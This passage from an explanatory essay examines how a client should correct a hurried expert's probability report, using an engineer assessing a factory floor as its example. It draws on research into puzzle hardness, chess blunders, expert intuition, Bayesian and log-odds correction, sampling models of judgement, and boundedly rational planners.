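Suppose the items are worth $100 in total and the best set that fits is worth $60. A target of $58 gives an instance complexity of 0.02, and a target of $30 gives 0.30. Despite the name, a lower number means a harder puzzle. Instance complexity accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in average accuracy between route puzzles and 47 per cent between knapsack puzzles. It accounted for only 17 per cent between bulb puzzles, where every puzzle with a solution had the same score of zero. This measure, too, can be calculated only once the best answer is known, but a rough estimate of the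 margin may be available much earlier.

The engineer likewise has to say whether the load exceeds what the floor can carry. Suppose her ten-minute method can misjudge the load by 15 per cent. An error of that size can't change the verdict if the press would use 40 per cent of the floor's capacity, but it easily could if the press would use 95 per cent. The owner can estimate this percentage from the weight on the data sheet and the load the building's designers allowed for. Applying the finding to the engineer is an analogy, since Franco and colleagues tested randomly generated puzzles and leave open whether typical-case complexity works for real-life problems.

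The margin also determines whether a nearly correct answer is good enough. Although Murawski and Bossaerts's participants usually missed the best set, the sets they submitted were worth 97.4 per cent of the maximum on average. Their pay depended on that value, so most of their mistakes cost them little. But an engineer who overestimates a floor's strength by 3 per cent will wrongly call it safe if the load exceeds its true strength by 2 per cent.

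Some verdicts also take more work to prove than others. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* explains that "yes" is easy to prove in a knapsack task, because one suitable set is enough, whereas proving "no" may require ruling out every set. Similarly, the engineer can prove that the press is unsafe by finding one overloaded beam, but to prove that it is safe, she must check every beam and every way the floor might fail. A search that ends early therefore leaves more doubt about "safe" than about "unsafe". The evidence is mixed on whether people wrongly answer "no" more often than they wrongly answer "yes". In the bulb task, people were less accurate when a solution existed, as one would expect if they gave up searching and answered "no", but Franco and colleagues found no clear difference in the other two tasks.

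### Time allowed and time taken

In the chess results, time seems to matter little until a player has almost run out. In games where each player had three minutes for all their moves, the blunder rate was nearly flat while a player had more than about ten seconds left, but blunders became much more common in the last few seconds. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position. Franco and colleagues also found that people were less accurate when they took longer.

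People think for longer when they are unsure, so these results do not mean that thinking makes people worse. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants planned as many steps at the start of a puzzle as it required, from one to eight. If the engineer usually answers such questions in ten minutes and this time asks for an hour, the owner has learned that his floor is unusual. That is a reason to be more cautious about her answer, but not to refuse her the hour.

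*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) examines whether extra time helps players by comparing two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times in online games. A chess program estimated how much a long search would improve on the move that looks best after a very short one. The longer search made no difference in one position but raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points in the other. Players with longer time limits chose better moves only in the second position, and the gains levelled off as the limits increased. The evidence covers just two positions, and players chose their own time limits, so the slower games may have attracted different people.

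*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) avoided that problem by setting the time limits at random. Thirty people played a version of noughts and crosses on a four-by-nine board, aiming to get four in a row. They had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. The researchers estimated how far ahead people planned by fitting a model of limited search to their moves. People planned further ahead when they had more time, but they did not play measurably better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more of what was on the board at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit.

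Experts can also use extra time to refine a bad start. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people rarely removed items they had put into the knapsack early on. The further their first full knapsack was from the best one, the further their final answer tended to be. They also kept searching long after their results had stopped improving. An engineer who starts by treating the press as an evenly spread load may spend the rest of the day refining that calculation. The extra time will help more if she uses it to consider what she left out, such as the separate feet and the vibration.

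### What experts do better

Van Opheusden and colleagues also followed 30 people who played their game over five sessions. The players' ratings rose by about 90 points, of which the researchers attribute 46 to fewer lapses of attention and 36 to planning about one step deeper. The players moved faster in later sessions, so slower play can't explain the deeper planning. A thousand users of a mobile game showed the same two improvements in their first 100 games and got better at judging a position at a glance. All these estimates depend on the model, because nobody can observe planning depth directly.

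*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places this work in a long debate about whether experts mainly search further ahead or mainly recognise patterns. One older estimate is that chess masters know between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which let them find a good move without calculating every possibility. The answer affects how far to trust a hurried expert. If the engineer relies mostly on recognition, she may keep most of her skill when she has only ten minutes, provided the floor resembles ones she knows. The time limit removes much of her advantage over a less skilled engineer if she relies mostly on longer calculation.

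The chess studies seem to differ on who gains most from extra time. Anderson and colleagues found that having more time cut the blunder rate by a larger proportion for stronger players. In the position where Kuperwajs and colleagues found that thinking helped, weaker players improved more, because stronger players already chose good moves under the tightest time limit. Both can be true, since the first result is about the proportional change in blunder rate and the second is about how much better the moves became.

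Greater skill does not help with every problem. In a few common chess endgame positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues could not attribute these blunders to deliberate sacrifice, because the players had a forced win and gained nothing by giving it up.

### Fields that teach their experts

Chess players soon learn whether they have won, but people in many professions seldom find out whether their judgements were right. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience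 must bring immediate and accurate feedback, which it can do only if the task is predictable.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it, because sick infants show early signs and an experienced nurse has seen many of them. Stock traders lack reliable cues, because if public information could predict the price of a share, the price would already reflect it.

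Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician in the early twentieth century who often suspected that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true, which would have made his record look excellent.

An expert's confidence is not enough to show that their judgment can be trusted. People usually can't tell whether an intuition comes from real skill or from a rough shortcut, and they often feel confident because their evidence is consistent, even when it is weak. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by how predictable the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

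In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that differences between tasks explain why some researchers admired experts and others did not. Psychologists who studied reasoning often looked at stable subjects such as physics, while those who studied decisions looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau found good performance among test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think expertise is usually uneven in this way, so an owner should ask about an engineer's experience with heavy machines as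 well as her general experience.

### From games to professions

A puzzle is hard when the answer takes a lot of working out. A medical diagnosis can also be hard because information is missing, as when two illnesses produce the same symptoms in the first week. Long-range political forecasting is an extreme case. Kahneman and Klein conclude that it is impossible, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. A measure of computational hardness could not have identified this lack of information.

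The chess result that difficulty predicts error better than skill may not hold in other fields. How well a factor predicts error depends partly on how much it varies. In a clinic where most cases are routine and the staff range from students to specialists, skill might be the better predictor. Licensing makes skill a weaker predictor, because it keeps out the least skilled and so narrows the range. Anderson and colleagues ask whether the doctor's experience or the difficulty of the case matters more for errors in diagnosis, but they don't answer this. Their results on time are even harder to apply to other fields, because a curve that flattens after ten seconds doesn't show the difference between ten minutes and a day.

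Structural engineering combines reliable physics with poor feedback. The same beam under the same load behaves in much the same way each time, so there are consistent patterns for an engineer to learn. But designers allow a safety margin, so a floor may stand for decades after someone has miscalculated its load. If an engineer wrongly decides that a floor can't support a press, nobody installs the press and she never learns that the floor would have held. She could use her ten-minute method for years without discovering how inaccurate it is, unless someone measures the floors afterwards or repeats her calculations in full.

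### A checklist for the floor

The owner can ask these questions before he hears the engineer's verdict:

- How close is the load to the limit? If the press would use less than half of what the floor can carry, a rough calculation may be enough. Near the limit, a small error can reverse the verdict.
- What would she have to leave out? For this press, probably the separate feet and the vibration.
- Who set the time limit? If the owner set it, he can offer her longer. If she asks for much longer than usual, the floor is probably a hard one.
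- Has she done this particular job before? Years of work on office floors are weaker evidence than a few years of work on floors that carry presses.
- How would she have learned of earlier mistakes? Measurements taken after a press was running are much better feedback than the fact that no floor has collapsed.
- Could she settle the question from the drawings? If the main doubt is about hidden rust, he needs an inspection first.

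## Correcting a report for expected error

The owner has gone through his checklist and is worried, because the press would load the floor close to its limit and the engineer has had only ten minutes. He now has to turn her report of 90 per cent into a credence of his own.

### The report as evidence

A thermometer that reads two degrees high is still useful to someone who knows about the error. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, treated expert opinion in a similar way and presented the first fully Bayesian theory of how to use it. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, explains the idea by comparing consulting an expert to running an experiment. The engineer's 90 per cent sums up what she thinks, but the owner has to treat it as a piece of data and work out what it is evidence of.

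To do this, he asks how likely she would be to give this figure if the floor were sound, and how likely if it were weak. Bayes' theorem then says

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if sound / chance of this report if weak).

Suppose someone thinks a floor is equally likely to be sound or weak, and a hurried engineer reports a 90 per cent chance that it is sound. If hurried engineers give that figure for 30 per cent of sound floors and 10 per cent of weak ones, the report is three times as likely when the floor is sound, so the person's credence that it is sound should rise to 75 per cent. If engineers give that figure equally often for both kinds of floor, the person's credence should stay at 50 per cent.

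The probability an expert states may be far from the one a listener should hold after hearing it. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, imagine a meteorologist who always gives a 60 per cent chance of rain before a wet day and 40 per cent before a dry one. A listener who knows this can be sure of rain on hearing "60 per cent".

Morris's second paper, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), proves a rule for using a calibrated expert's opinion about a continuous quantity. The listener multiplies the expert's probability distribution by his own and rescales the result to total 1. Suppose the owner thinks the floor will give way at about 10 tonnes and the engineer thinks about 14, each with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. If both distributions are bell curves, the product is a bell curve centred on 12 tonnes with a standard deviation of 1.4,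 so the owner ends up more certain than either of them was. That makes sense if they relied on separate evidence, but if both got their figures from the same drawings, he has counted the drawings twice. Valsecchi mentions the extreme case of a yes-man, who repeats the listener's own opinion. A listener who treats this as new evidence will become more confident for no reason.

### Reconciling inconsistent answers

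The engineer gave a 70 per cent chance that the floor would hold and, at another time, a 40 per cent chance that it would fail. These estimates can't both be right, but the laws of probability don't determine which to change. The owner could settle on 70 and 30, 60 and 40, or something in between.

Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, describe an American defence official with the same problem. He estimated the number of Soviet soldiers in Eastern Europe in several ways, such as adjusting a 1976 figure for growth and scaling up a reliable figure for one part of Poland. His estimates were quite different and supported different defence decisions. Brown and Lindley argue that choosing between such estimates requires a further judgement about how precise each one is. One measure they consider is stability, or how little an estimate would change if the person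 thought about it for longer. Lindley and colleagues illustrate this with a coin and a thumbtack. More thought is unlikely to change anyone's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of heads, but different ways of thinking about the tack could give very different chances that it lands on its head.

Lindley and colleagues compare the listener to a surveyor whose measurements of angles and distances contradict the laws of geometry. They suppose that the expert has an underlying set of coherent probabilities and that her stated figures differ from these by some error. The listener then needs his own prior credence in the event and a view of both what the expert's underlying probability tends to be when the event happens and when it doesn't, and how far her stated figures differ from it.

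He can use this model to estimate the expert's underlying probability (the internal approach) or to update his own credence in the event (the external approach).

In the internal approach, the engineer's 40 per cent for "fail" counts as 60 per cent for "hold", so she has given two figures for the same claim, 70 and 60 per cent, or 0.85 and 0.41 in log-odds. If the two errors are independent and equally large, and the owner has no strong prior view of her underlying probability, his best estimate is the average of the log-odds, 0.63, or 65 per cent. The error in this average has half the variance of the error in a single answer.

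In an example that Lindley and colleagues work through with the same pair of figures, the external approach gives 77 per cent. Their listener starts at even odds and believes that the expert's underlying log-odds average 1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1. An expert with that record is too cautious, so the listener should be more confident than she is. The owner needs a credence about the floor, so he wants the external answer. Lindley and colleagues show that he can use the internal estimate instead if he would have been willing to adopt the expert's underlying probability had he known it.

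A listener can also reduce noise by asking about the same thing in different ways. In another of their examples, someone gives a 70 per cent chance of an energy crisis, but also gives 50 per cent if new solar methods arrive, 80 per cent if they don't, and an even chance that they will. The conditional answers imply 65 per cent, and combining them with the direct answer gives 67. If the errors are independent, the combined figure has a third of the variance of the direct answer. If every pair of answers has a correlation of 0.5, the combined figure is still 67, but its variance is only a third lower than the direct answer's. Correlation is likely because people consider the same factors each time, so if the engineer forgets vibration in one answer, she will probably forget it in the next.

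### The log-odds correction

For a single report, the owner can get by with four numbers. Let θ be the full-computation answer in log-odds. The engineer's report, also in log-odds, is

r = θ + b + e,

where b is her bias and e is noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Before he hears her, the owner's beliefs about θ form a bell curve with mean m and variance τ². The noise follows a bell curve too.

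Lindley and colleagues give two reasons for working in log-odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which suits bell curves. And people tend to judge probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely, in percentage points, than those near a half, so an error of constant size is more plausible in log-odds than in probabilities.

The owner has two sources of information about θ. His prior suggests m, and the report suggests r − b. The probability of a value of θ, given both, is proportional to

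exp[−(θ − m)²/2τ²] × exp[−(r − b − θ)²/2σ²].

This is another bell curve, so its peak is also its mean. At the peak, the pull of the prior balances the pull of the report:

(θ − m)/τ² = (r − b − θ)/σ².

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate,

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)](r − b − m).

The fraction in square brackets is the weight on the report. It is close to 1 if the noise is small compared with the owner's uncertainty, and close to 0 if the noise is much larger. The remaining variance is τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²).

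Suppose the owner has no idea whether the floor is strong enough, so m = 0. He sets τ at 1.5, meaning he expects about two-thirds of full calculations on floors like his to give answers between 18 and 82 per cent. He knows of no bias, so b = 0. The report of 90 per cent is 2.20 in log-odds. He takes σ to be 2 for ten minutes' work and 1 for a day's, since even a day's calculation can contain slips. In practice he would need past reports to estimate σ and b.

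| Time spent | σ | Weight on report | Corrected log-odds | Converted to a probability | Owner's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 2 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 69% | 65% |
| A day | 1 | 0.69 | 1.52 | 82% | 79% |

The last two columns differ because the owner is still unsure of θ. After the ten-minute report, θ has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If θ equals its mean, the full-computation answer is 69 per cent. If θ is one standard deviation higher, the answer is 88 per cent, a rise of 19 points. If it is one standard deviation lower, the answer is 40 per cent, a drop of 29 points. Because the drop is larger than the rise, the average over all possible answers is only 65 per cent. The gap is smaller after a day's work because less uncertainty remains.

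If the engineer has a known bias, the owner subtracts it first. Suppose her quick answers are too high by 0.5 in log-odds because they leave out vibration. The owner then treats her 90 per cent as about 85, and his credence after the ten-minute report is 62 per cent instead of 65.

All this assumes that the owner would adopt the full-computation answer if he knew it. He shouldn't if he has seen rust that the drawings don't show, or if he thinks such experts are too cautious even after finishing their calculations. In one of Lindley and colleagues' examples, a listener who thinks the expert is too cautious hears 82 per cent and moves to 92. If the listener had taken the expert's underlying probabilities at face value, the same report would have led him to a credence of 77 per cent.

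Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, raises four objections to asking real people to update on experts in this Bayesian way. People may never have considered the claim, as when a weather app gives a 30 per cent chance of a hurricane in London. They would need expectations about every report that every expert might make. Their uninformed priors would affect the result, and the expert's actual figure would affect it only through their expectations about that figure. Roussos prefers to treat deference as a separate way of revising beliefs.

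The log-odds correction reduces some of these difficulties. The owner asked about the floor himself, so he has at least considered the question. Four numbers cover every report the engineer could make, and her figure appears directly in the formula. His prior is harder to remove. If he distrusts it, he can make τ very large and bring the weight on the report close to 1, but his credence after ten minutes' work would still be only about 80 per cent, because the noise remains. A very large τ is also a strong opinion, since it means he expects a full calculation to leave almost no doubt either way.

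Lindley and colleagues address a related objection, that if the listener can be coherent, the expert should be able to be coherent too. They reply that coherence has to be assumed at some stage, or every correction would itself need correcting. They think it reasonable to assume that a fallible person with time, pencil and paper can find and repair inconsistencies. The owner may have enough time to do this even when the engineer doesn't, because choosing four numbers is much less work than analysing a floor.

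### When the correction is complete

The owner has corrected the report enough when he expects the remaining error to average zero. The raw report of 90 per cent was predictably too high, since on his numbers for ten minutes' work there is an 88 per cent chance that a full calculation would give a lower figure. Once he has moved to 65 per cent, the average of the answers that a full calculation might give is also 65 per cent. He may still think one direction more likely. Here there is a 56 per cent chance that the full answer is above 65 per cent, but the possible falls are larger than the possible rises, so they balance on average.

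Bayesian reasoners have this property when they expect new evidence, because if they could predict that the evidence would raise their estimate on average, they would raise it now. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for an equivalent for a reasoner whose only uncertainty comes from unfinished calculation. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such reasoning to understand neural networks.

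A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. It doesn't look for new arguments, much as a program that checks proofs doesn't invent them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. Before any roots are calculated, a sensible guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The first digit turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the correct total.

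Their principle of unpredictable errors says that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One formal version, iterated estimation, uses a set of arguments S and a larger set T that includes S. Writing G for the estimator and Y for the expression, it requires

G(G(Y | T) | S) = G(Y | S).

When the estimator has only the arguments in S, the estimate it expects to give after considering T must equal its present estimate. For example, if its estimate is 90.5 after the first digit is revealed, its expected estimate after the second is revealed must also be 90.5.

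A second condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates not help it predict the error either. The owner would break a similar rule if he knew that the engineer overrates floors under heavy machines but used the same b for every machine, because the weight of the press would then predict the remaining error.

An algorithm could exploit a loophole in iterated estimation by recognising questions about its later estimates and always answering with its present one. Similarly, an expert who insists that she never expects to change her mind has not shown that her estimates are any good.

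Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried an objective condition, which they call accuracy. It requires the errors to average zero over a known range of problems and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. Applying this condition to the floors gives the log-odds correction again. If m and b are zero and the owner estimates θ as k times the report, his error is uncorrelated with the report only when the average of (θ − kr)r is zero. The average of θr is τ² and the average of r² is τ² + σ², so k must be τ²/(τ² + σ²), the same weight as before. The engineer's raw reports fail this test even though her errors average zero over all floors, because her high reports are too high on average and her low reports too low.

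Accuracy is difficult to use as a condition on estimates for harder problems. Christiano and colleagues studied how to estimate the average product of several related random quantities by combining simple partial calculations. They proved that finding the right weights for the combination can be computationally intractable. In another problem, the weights that satisfied the condition could give a negative estimate for a quantity that cannot be negative. ARC rejected accuracy as a general definition and said in 2024 that it had not found a satisfactory one. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on a narrower problem. It presents a method for estimating the average error of simple, untrained neural networks without running them on random samples, and the method is substantially more efficient than sampling.

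The owner has limited time too, so he can check her errors against only a few obvious predictors, such as the report itself, the weight of the machine and the time she spent.

### When the error model is wrong

The easiest mistake is to correct twice for the engineer's haste. If her 90 per cent already allows for it, an owner who treats the figure as a raw calculation will wrongly lower it to 65. Her past reports can help him tell whether she has already corrected for it. With τ at 1.5 and σ at 2, raw ten-minute reports should have a standard deviation of 2.5 in log-odds, compared with 1.5 for the full-computation answers. If she had corrected them herself, the standard deviation would be only 0.9. So if her quick answers are much less spread out than her day-long ones, she is probably already making an allowance.

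The owner may also have the wrong σ. Suppose her noise is really 2 but he thinks it is 0.5. He gives her report a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.36 and ends up at 87 per cent. Over many floors, the average squared error of his estimates of θ would be 3.3, compared with 1.4 if he used the right weight and 2.3 if he ignored her report. In general, using an unbiased report is worse than ignoring it if the listener gives it more than twice the right weight.

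An owner who is unsure about σ should lean towards a larger figure, because overestimating the noise is safer than underestimating it. If σ is really 1 and he thinks it is 2, his average squared error is 1.1 instead of the 0.7 he would get with the correct σ, but that is still much better than ignoring the expert.

The third problem is that large errors may be more common than a bell curve allows, because the engineer may occasionally read the wrong row of a table or confuse pounds with kilograms. Under the formula, a more extreme report always moves the owner's estimate further. Suppose nine in ten of her reports have a σ of 1, and one in ten contains a gross slip that raises σ to 6. The other numbers stay the same.

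| Report | Credence if σ is always 1 | Chance of a gross slip, given the report | Credence allowing for slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 6% | 78% |
| 99% | 95% | 39% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 59% |

A report of 99.9 per cent should now persuade him less than a report of 90. It is far higher than he thought a full calculation could give, so a slip is the more likely explanation. This depends on his prior as well as her errors. If he knew that a few floors in town were built for locomotives, he would expect an occasional answer of 99.9 per cent and have less reason to suspect a slip.

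The formula also assumes that the engineer's error does not depend on the right answer. If she starts from a default such as "most floors hold" and runs out of time before moving far from it, her reports will be too high for weak floors and too low for very strong ones, so no single value of b can correct them.

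## Modelling how the expert computes

Suppose the engineer starts from the assumption that 80 per cent of floors hold, and in ten minutes gets only halfway from there to the answer full computation would give. When the full answer is 20 per cent, she reports 50, and when it is 98, she reports 89. An owner who knows how she works can recover the full answer by doubling the distance between her figure and 80 per cent.

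The log-odds correction treated any errors in her ten minutes as noise of a certain size. The alternative is to model the steps that produced her reported figure and work out which full-computation answers would have led to it.

### Imagining a few scenarios

The engineer might imagine several scenarios, such as a beam slightly weaker than its rating or the press running at full speed, and report the share in which the floor holds. If the floor holds in four out of five, she says 80 per cent. If her scenarios are a fair selection, the share in an unlimited number of them would be the full-computation answer, p.

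Before he hears her, the owner needs a prior for p. A convenient one is the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is proportional to p(1−p). It peaks at 50 per cent and falls to zero at both ends. If the floor holds in k of n independent scenarios, the probability of that result is proportional to p^k(1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives

p^(k+1) × (1−p)^(n−k+1),

which is another Beta distribution, with a mean of (k+2)/(n+4). The prior has the same effect as four extra scenarios, two in which the floor holds and two in which it fails.

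| Report | Owner's credence if n = 5 | Owner's credence if n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (4+2)/(5+4) = 67% | (40+2)/(50+4) = 78% |
| 100% | (5+2)/(5+4) = 78% | (50+2)/(50+4) = 96% |

The log-odds correction can't use a report of 100 per cent, because its log-odds are infinite. A model of how the engineer computes can explain such a report. A floor with a one-in-twenty chance of failing will survive all five imagined scenarios 77 per cent of the time, so an engineer who simply counts the scenarios it survives will often report 100 per cent.

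People may not report the raw count, however. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people judge probabilities by drawing instances from memory or imagination, and then moderate the result because they have drawn so few. One of their examples is throwing a ball at a coconut. Someone who imagines a single throw, which hits, would have to report 100 per cent if they used the raw count. A Bayesian sampler adds β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures and reports

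(k + β)/(n + 2β).

With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives two-thirds.

This makes the estimates more accurate on average but inconsistent with each other. Suppose the imagined throw also knocks the coconut off its stick. The sampler then assigns a probability of two-thirds to "hit", two-thirds to "hit and knocked off" and one-third to "hit but not knocked off". The last two should add up to two-thirds, but they add up to 1.

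If the engineer works like this, she may already have made the owner's correction for him. With β = 2, she reports 67 per cent after four successes in five, and an owner with a Beta(2,2) prior should adopt that figure. If he mistakes it for an uncorrected proportion and corrects it again, he gets 59 per cent. With a smaller β, she corrects less. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a suitable prior has a β of 0.27, based on how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" occur in British English. After four successes in five, she would then report 77 per cent, which the owner should still lower to 67.

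The owner can't work out β and n from the engineer's average reports, because an engineer with n = 10 and β = 1 gives the same reports on average as one with n = 20 and β = 2. Yet he should respond to them differently. If the first says 75 per cent, she has counted 8 successes in 10 and his own estimate should be 71 per cent, whereas the second would have counted 16 in 20 and his estimate should be 75. He can tell them apart by how much their answers vary. If p were 80 per cent and each answered the same question many times with fresh scenarios, the standard deviation of the answers would be about 11 percentage points for the first engineer and about 7 for the second.

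Fintan Costello and Paul Watts have a rival theory that explains the same moderation without hedging. In their theory, people count instances but misread some, taking a success for a failure or the reverse, which also pulls their answers towards 50 per cent. The two theories predict the same average answers to simple questions but different answers to conditional ones, such as how likely frost is on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students at Warwick about the English weather and found that the Bayesian sampler best explained the average answers of 40, and the misreading theory those of 18. In a second experiment, the sampler best explained the average answers of 52 out of 84 people. The results were mixed when the researchers fitted individual answers instead of each person's averages, and in the second experiment the misreading theory did better once they allowed for larger samples.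 Both experiments tested whether each person's answers agreed with one another, so they show little about how close an expert's answers come to the truth.

The arithmetic above also assumes that each scenario is independent of the last. People listing animals tend to name related ones in a row, and an engineer who has just imagined a weak beam may well imagine another. Twenty similar scenarios may provide only as much information as five independent ones. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) includes this dependence in its model and extends the model to confidence judgements and response times, which could give a listener some evidence about n besides the report.

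### Leaning towards a default

The engineer who starts from "four floors in five hold" is leaning towards a default. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, describe this by the rule

average report = λ × right answer + (1 − λ) × default.

The weight λ is 1 for someone who works the problem out exactly, and falls towards 0 as their reasoning gets noisier.

Enke and Graeber tested the rule in online experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one task, a computer chose one of two bags of red and blue balls and drew some balls from it. Participants knew the contents of both bags and the initial odds, so they could calculate the probability that the balls came from bag A. They guessed this probability, then said how certain they were that the best possible guess was within one percentage point of theirs. When the right answer was 90 per cent, the fitted relationship implies an average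 guess of about 83 per cent from people who were fully certain and about 70 per cent from people who were half certain. The estimated default was close to 50 per cent.

Harder problems strengthened the effect. When the researchers disguised the numbers as arithmetic, for example by writing 10 per cent as (7×6/2 − 11) per cent, participants' uncertainty rose by 48 per cent and their guesses moved closer to the middle. This suggests that difficulty itself causes the leaning. Participants' stated uncertainty was only weakly correlated (0.17) with how far their guesses were from the right answer. An owner who asks the engineer how sure she is of her working will therefore learn only a little about how accurate her answer is.

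Another article called *Cognitive uncertainty*, by Enke and Graeber, describes how intelligence officers told Barack Obama in 2011 that the probability of Osama bin Laden being in a compound in Pakistan was between 30 and 95 per cent. Obama replied that it was "50:50", which Enke and Graeber interpret as a way of saying "I don't know".

The experiments don't show that a listener should push every such report away from 50 per cent. They start from a right answer and show that guesses fall short of it on average, whereas a listener starts from the report. If the engineer's quick working is noisy, some of her high figures come from floors she has overrated, and leaning towards the default removes some of that excess. If she leans by the right amount, the answers she would reach with full computation will average 80 per cent in the cases where she reports 80, so the owner should not adjust her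 figure.

He should push only if she leans too far. Let w be the weight she gives her own working and w* the weight its accuracy deserves. Her working must have suggested default + (report − default)/w. If the owner has the same default, he should keep a fraction w* of that distance, which gives

default + (w*/w) × (report − default).

Suppose the default is 50 per cent, and the engineer gives her calculations a weight of 0.5 when they deserve 0.8. If she reports 65 per cent, the owner should raise the figure to 74 per cent. If she instead gives them a weight of 0.8 when they deserve 0.5, and reports 74 per cent, he should lower it to 65 per cent.

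The owner may also have a better default than the expert. Say she leans towards 50 per cent, but he knows that four floors in five in the town would hold. Suppose she reports 50. If she has done some of the calculation, her working also suggested 50, and if it deserves half the weight, he should settle on 65. If she hasn't really begun, her report contains no information about this floor, and he should stay at 80.

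### Stopping the search early

An owner often hears a recommendation, such as "put the press by the north wall", instead of a probability. The Boltzmann model is a common way to represent imperfect choices. In it, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(a × value), so a larger a means fewer mistakes. If a is 1 and the two options are worth 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time.

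In the Boltzmann model, the chance of a mistake depends on how bad the mistake is but not on how hard it was to avoid. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a maze. An agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and heads for it when the route is easy to find. When finding the route takes more search, the agent goes to the blue star, even though the walk to the orange one has not become longer. The Boltzmann model cannot explain this change.

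Mistakes that follow a pattern can also make someone's most frequent choice a poor guide to what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, imagine someone who ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a model that allows only random mistakes, this person appears to prefer doughnuts. The authors' own model allows for the person setting out for the café but giving in to temptation when the route passes the shop, and it puts the probability that the person prefers the café at 59 per cent. When they showed similar routes to 120 people, the highest-rated explanations involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

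Evans and colleagues were studying temptation and false beliefs, but their method also works for a reasoner who runs out of time. The modeller writes a program that makes choices in the same flawed way as the reasoner, then uses Bayes' theorem to find which goals and flaws best explain the observed choices. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) does this for planners who search for a limited time, act on what they find, then search again. Its method can infer a person's goal even when they double back or make a mistake they can't undo.

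Jacob and colleagues infer the amount of searching as well. They call this amount the inference budget, and it might be the number of steps someone looks ahead or the number of positions they examine. For each person, the probability of the observed choices is

P(choices | goal) = Σ P(budget) × P(choices | goal, budget),

where the sum covers every possible budget. A computer then looks for the goal and the spread of budgets that make the choices most probable. This would be slow if it had to repeat the whole search for each budget. But many search methods can stop at any point and still give an answer, so a single long run produces the answers for all the shorter budgets on the way.

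The engineer's budget might be the number of checks she completes. Suppose she first treats the press as an evenly spread load and then, if she has time, checks the load under each foot. The owner finds three old jobs in which the floor passed the first check but would have failed the second. The engineer called two of these floors safe and one unsafe. Assume she misreports the result of her last check one time in ten. If she always stopped after the first check, the probability of those verdicts in that order would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081. If she always did both, it would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009. An owner who initially thought the two equally likely should now think it nine times as likely that she stops after the first check as that she does both.

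This greatly reduces the value of her next "safe". Suppose the new floor passes the first check and has an even chance of passing the second. If the owner were sure that she did both checks, her "safe" would raise that chance to 90 per cent. Because she probably stops after the first, her "safe" raises it only to 52 per cent. The owner might not notice this from her overall error rate, because the two checks may agree on most floors.

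The experiments of Jacob and colleagues support this approach more strongly in simulation than with real people. The table compares how often three kinds of model made the right prediction:

| Task | Same budget for everyone | Rival model with a fitted setting | Inferred budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents in mazes | 16% | 20% | 44% |
| People describing colours | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
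| People playing chess | 43.6% | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The maze agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the method recovered these budgets almost perfectly. But the researchers had generated the agents' moves with the same kind of search that the method assumes, so this was a test under ideal conditions.

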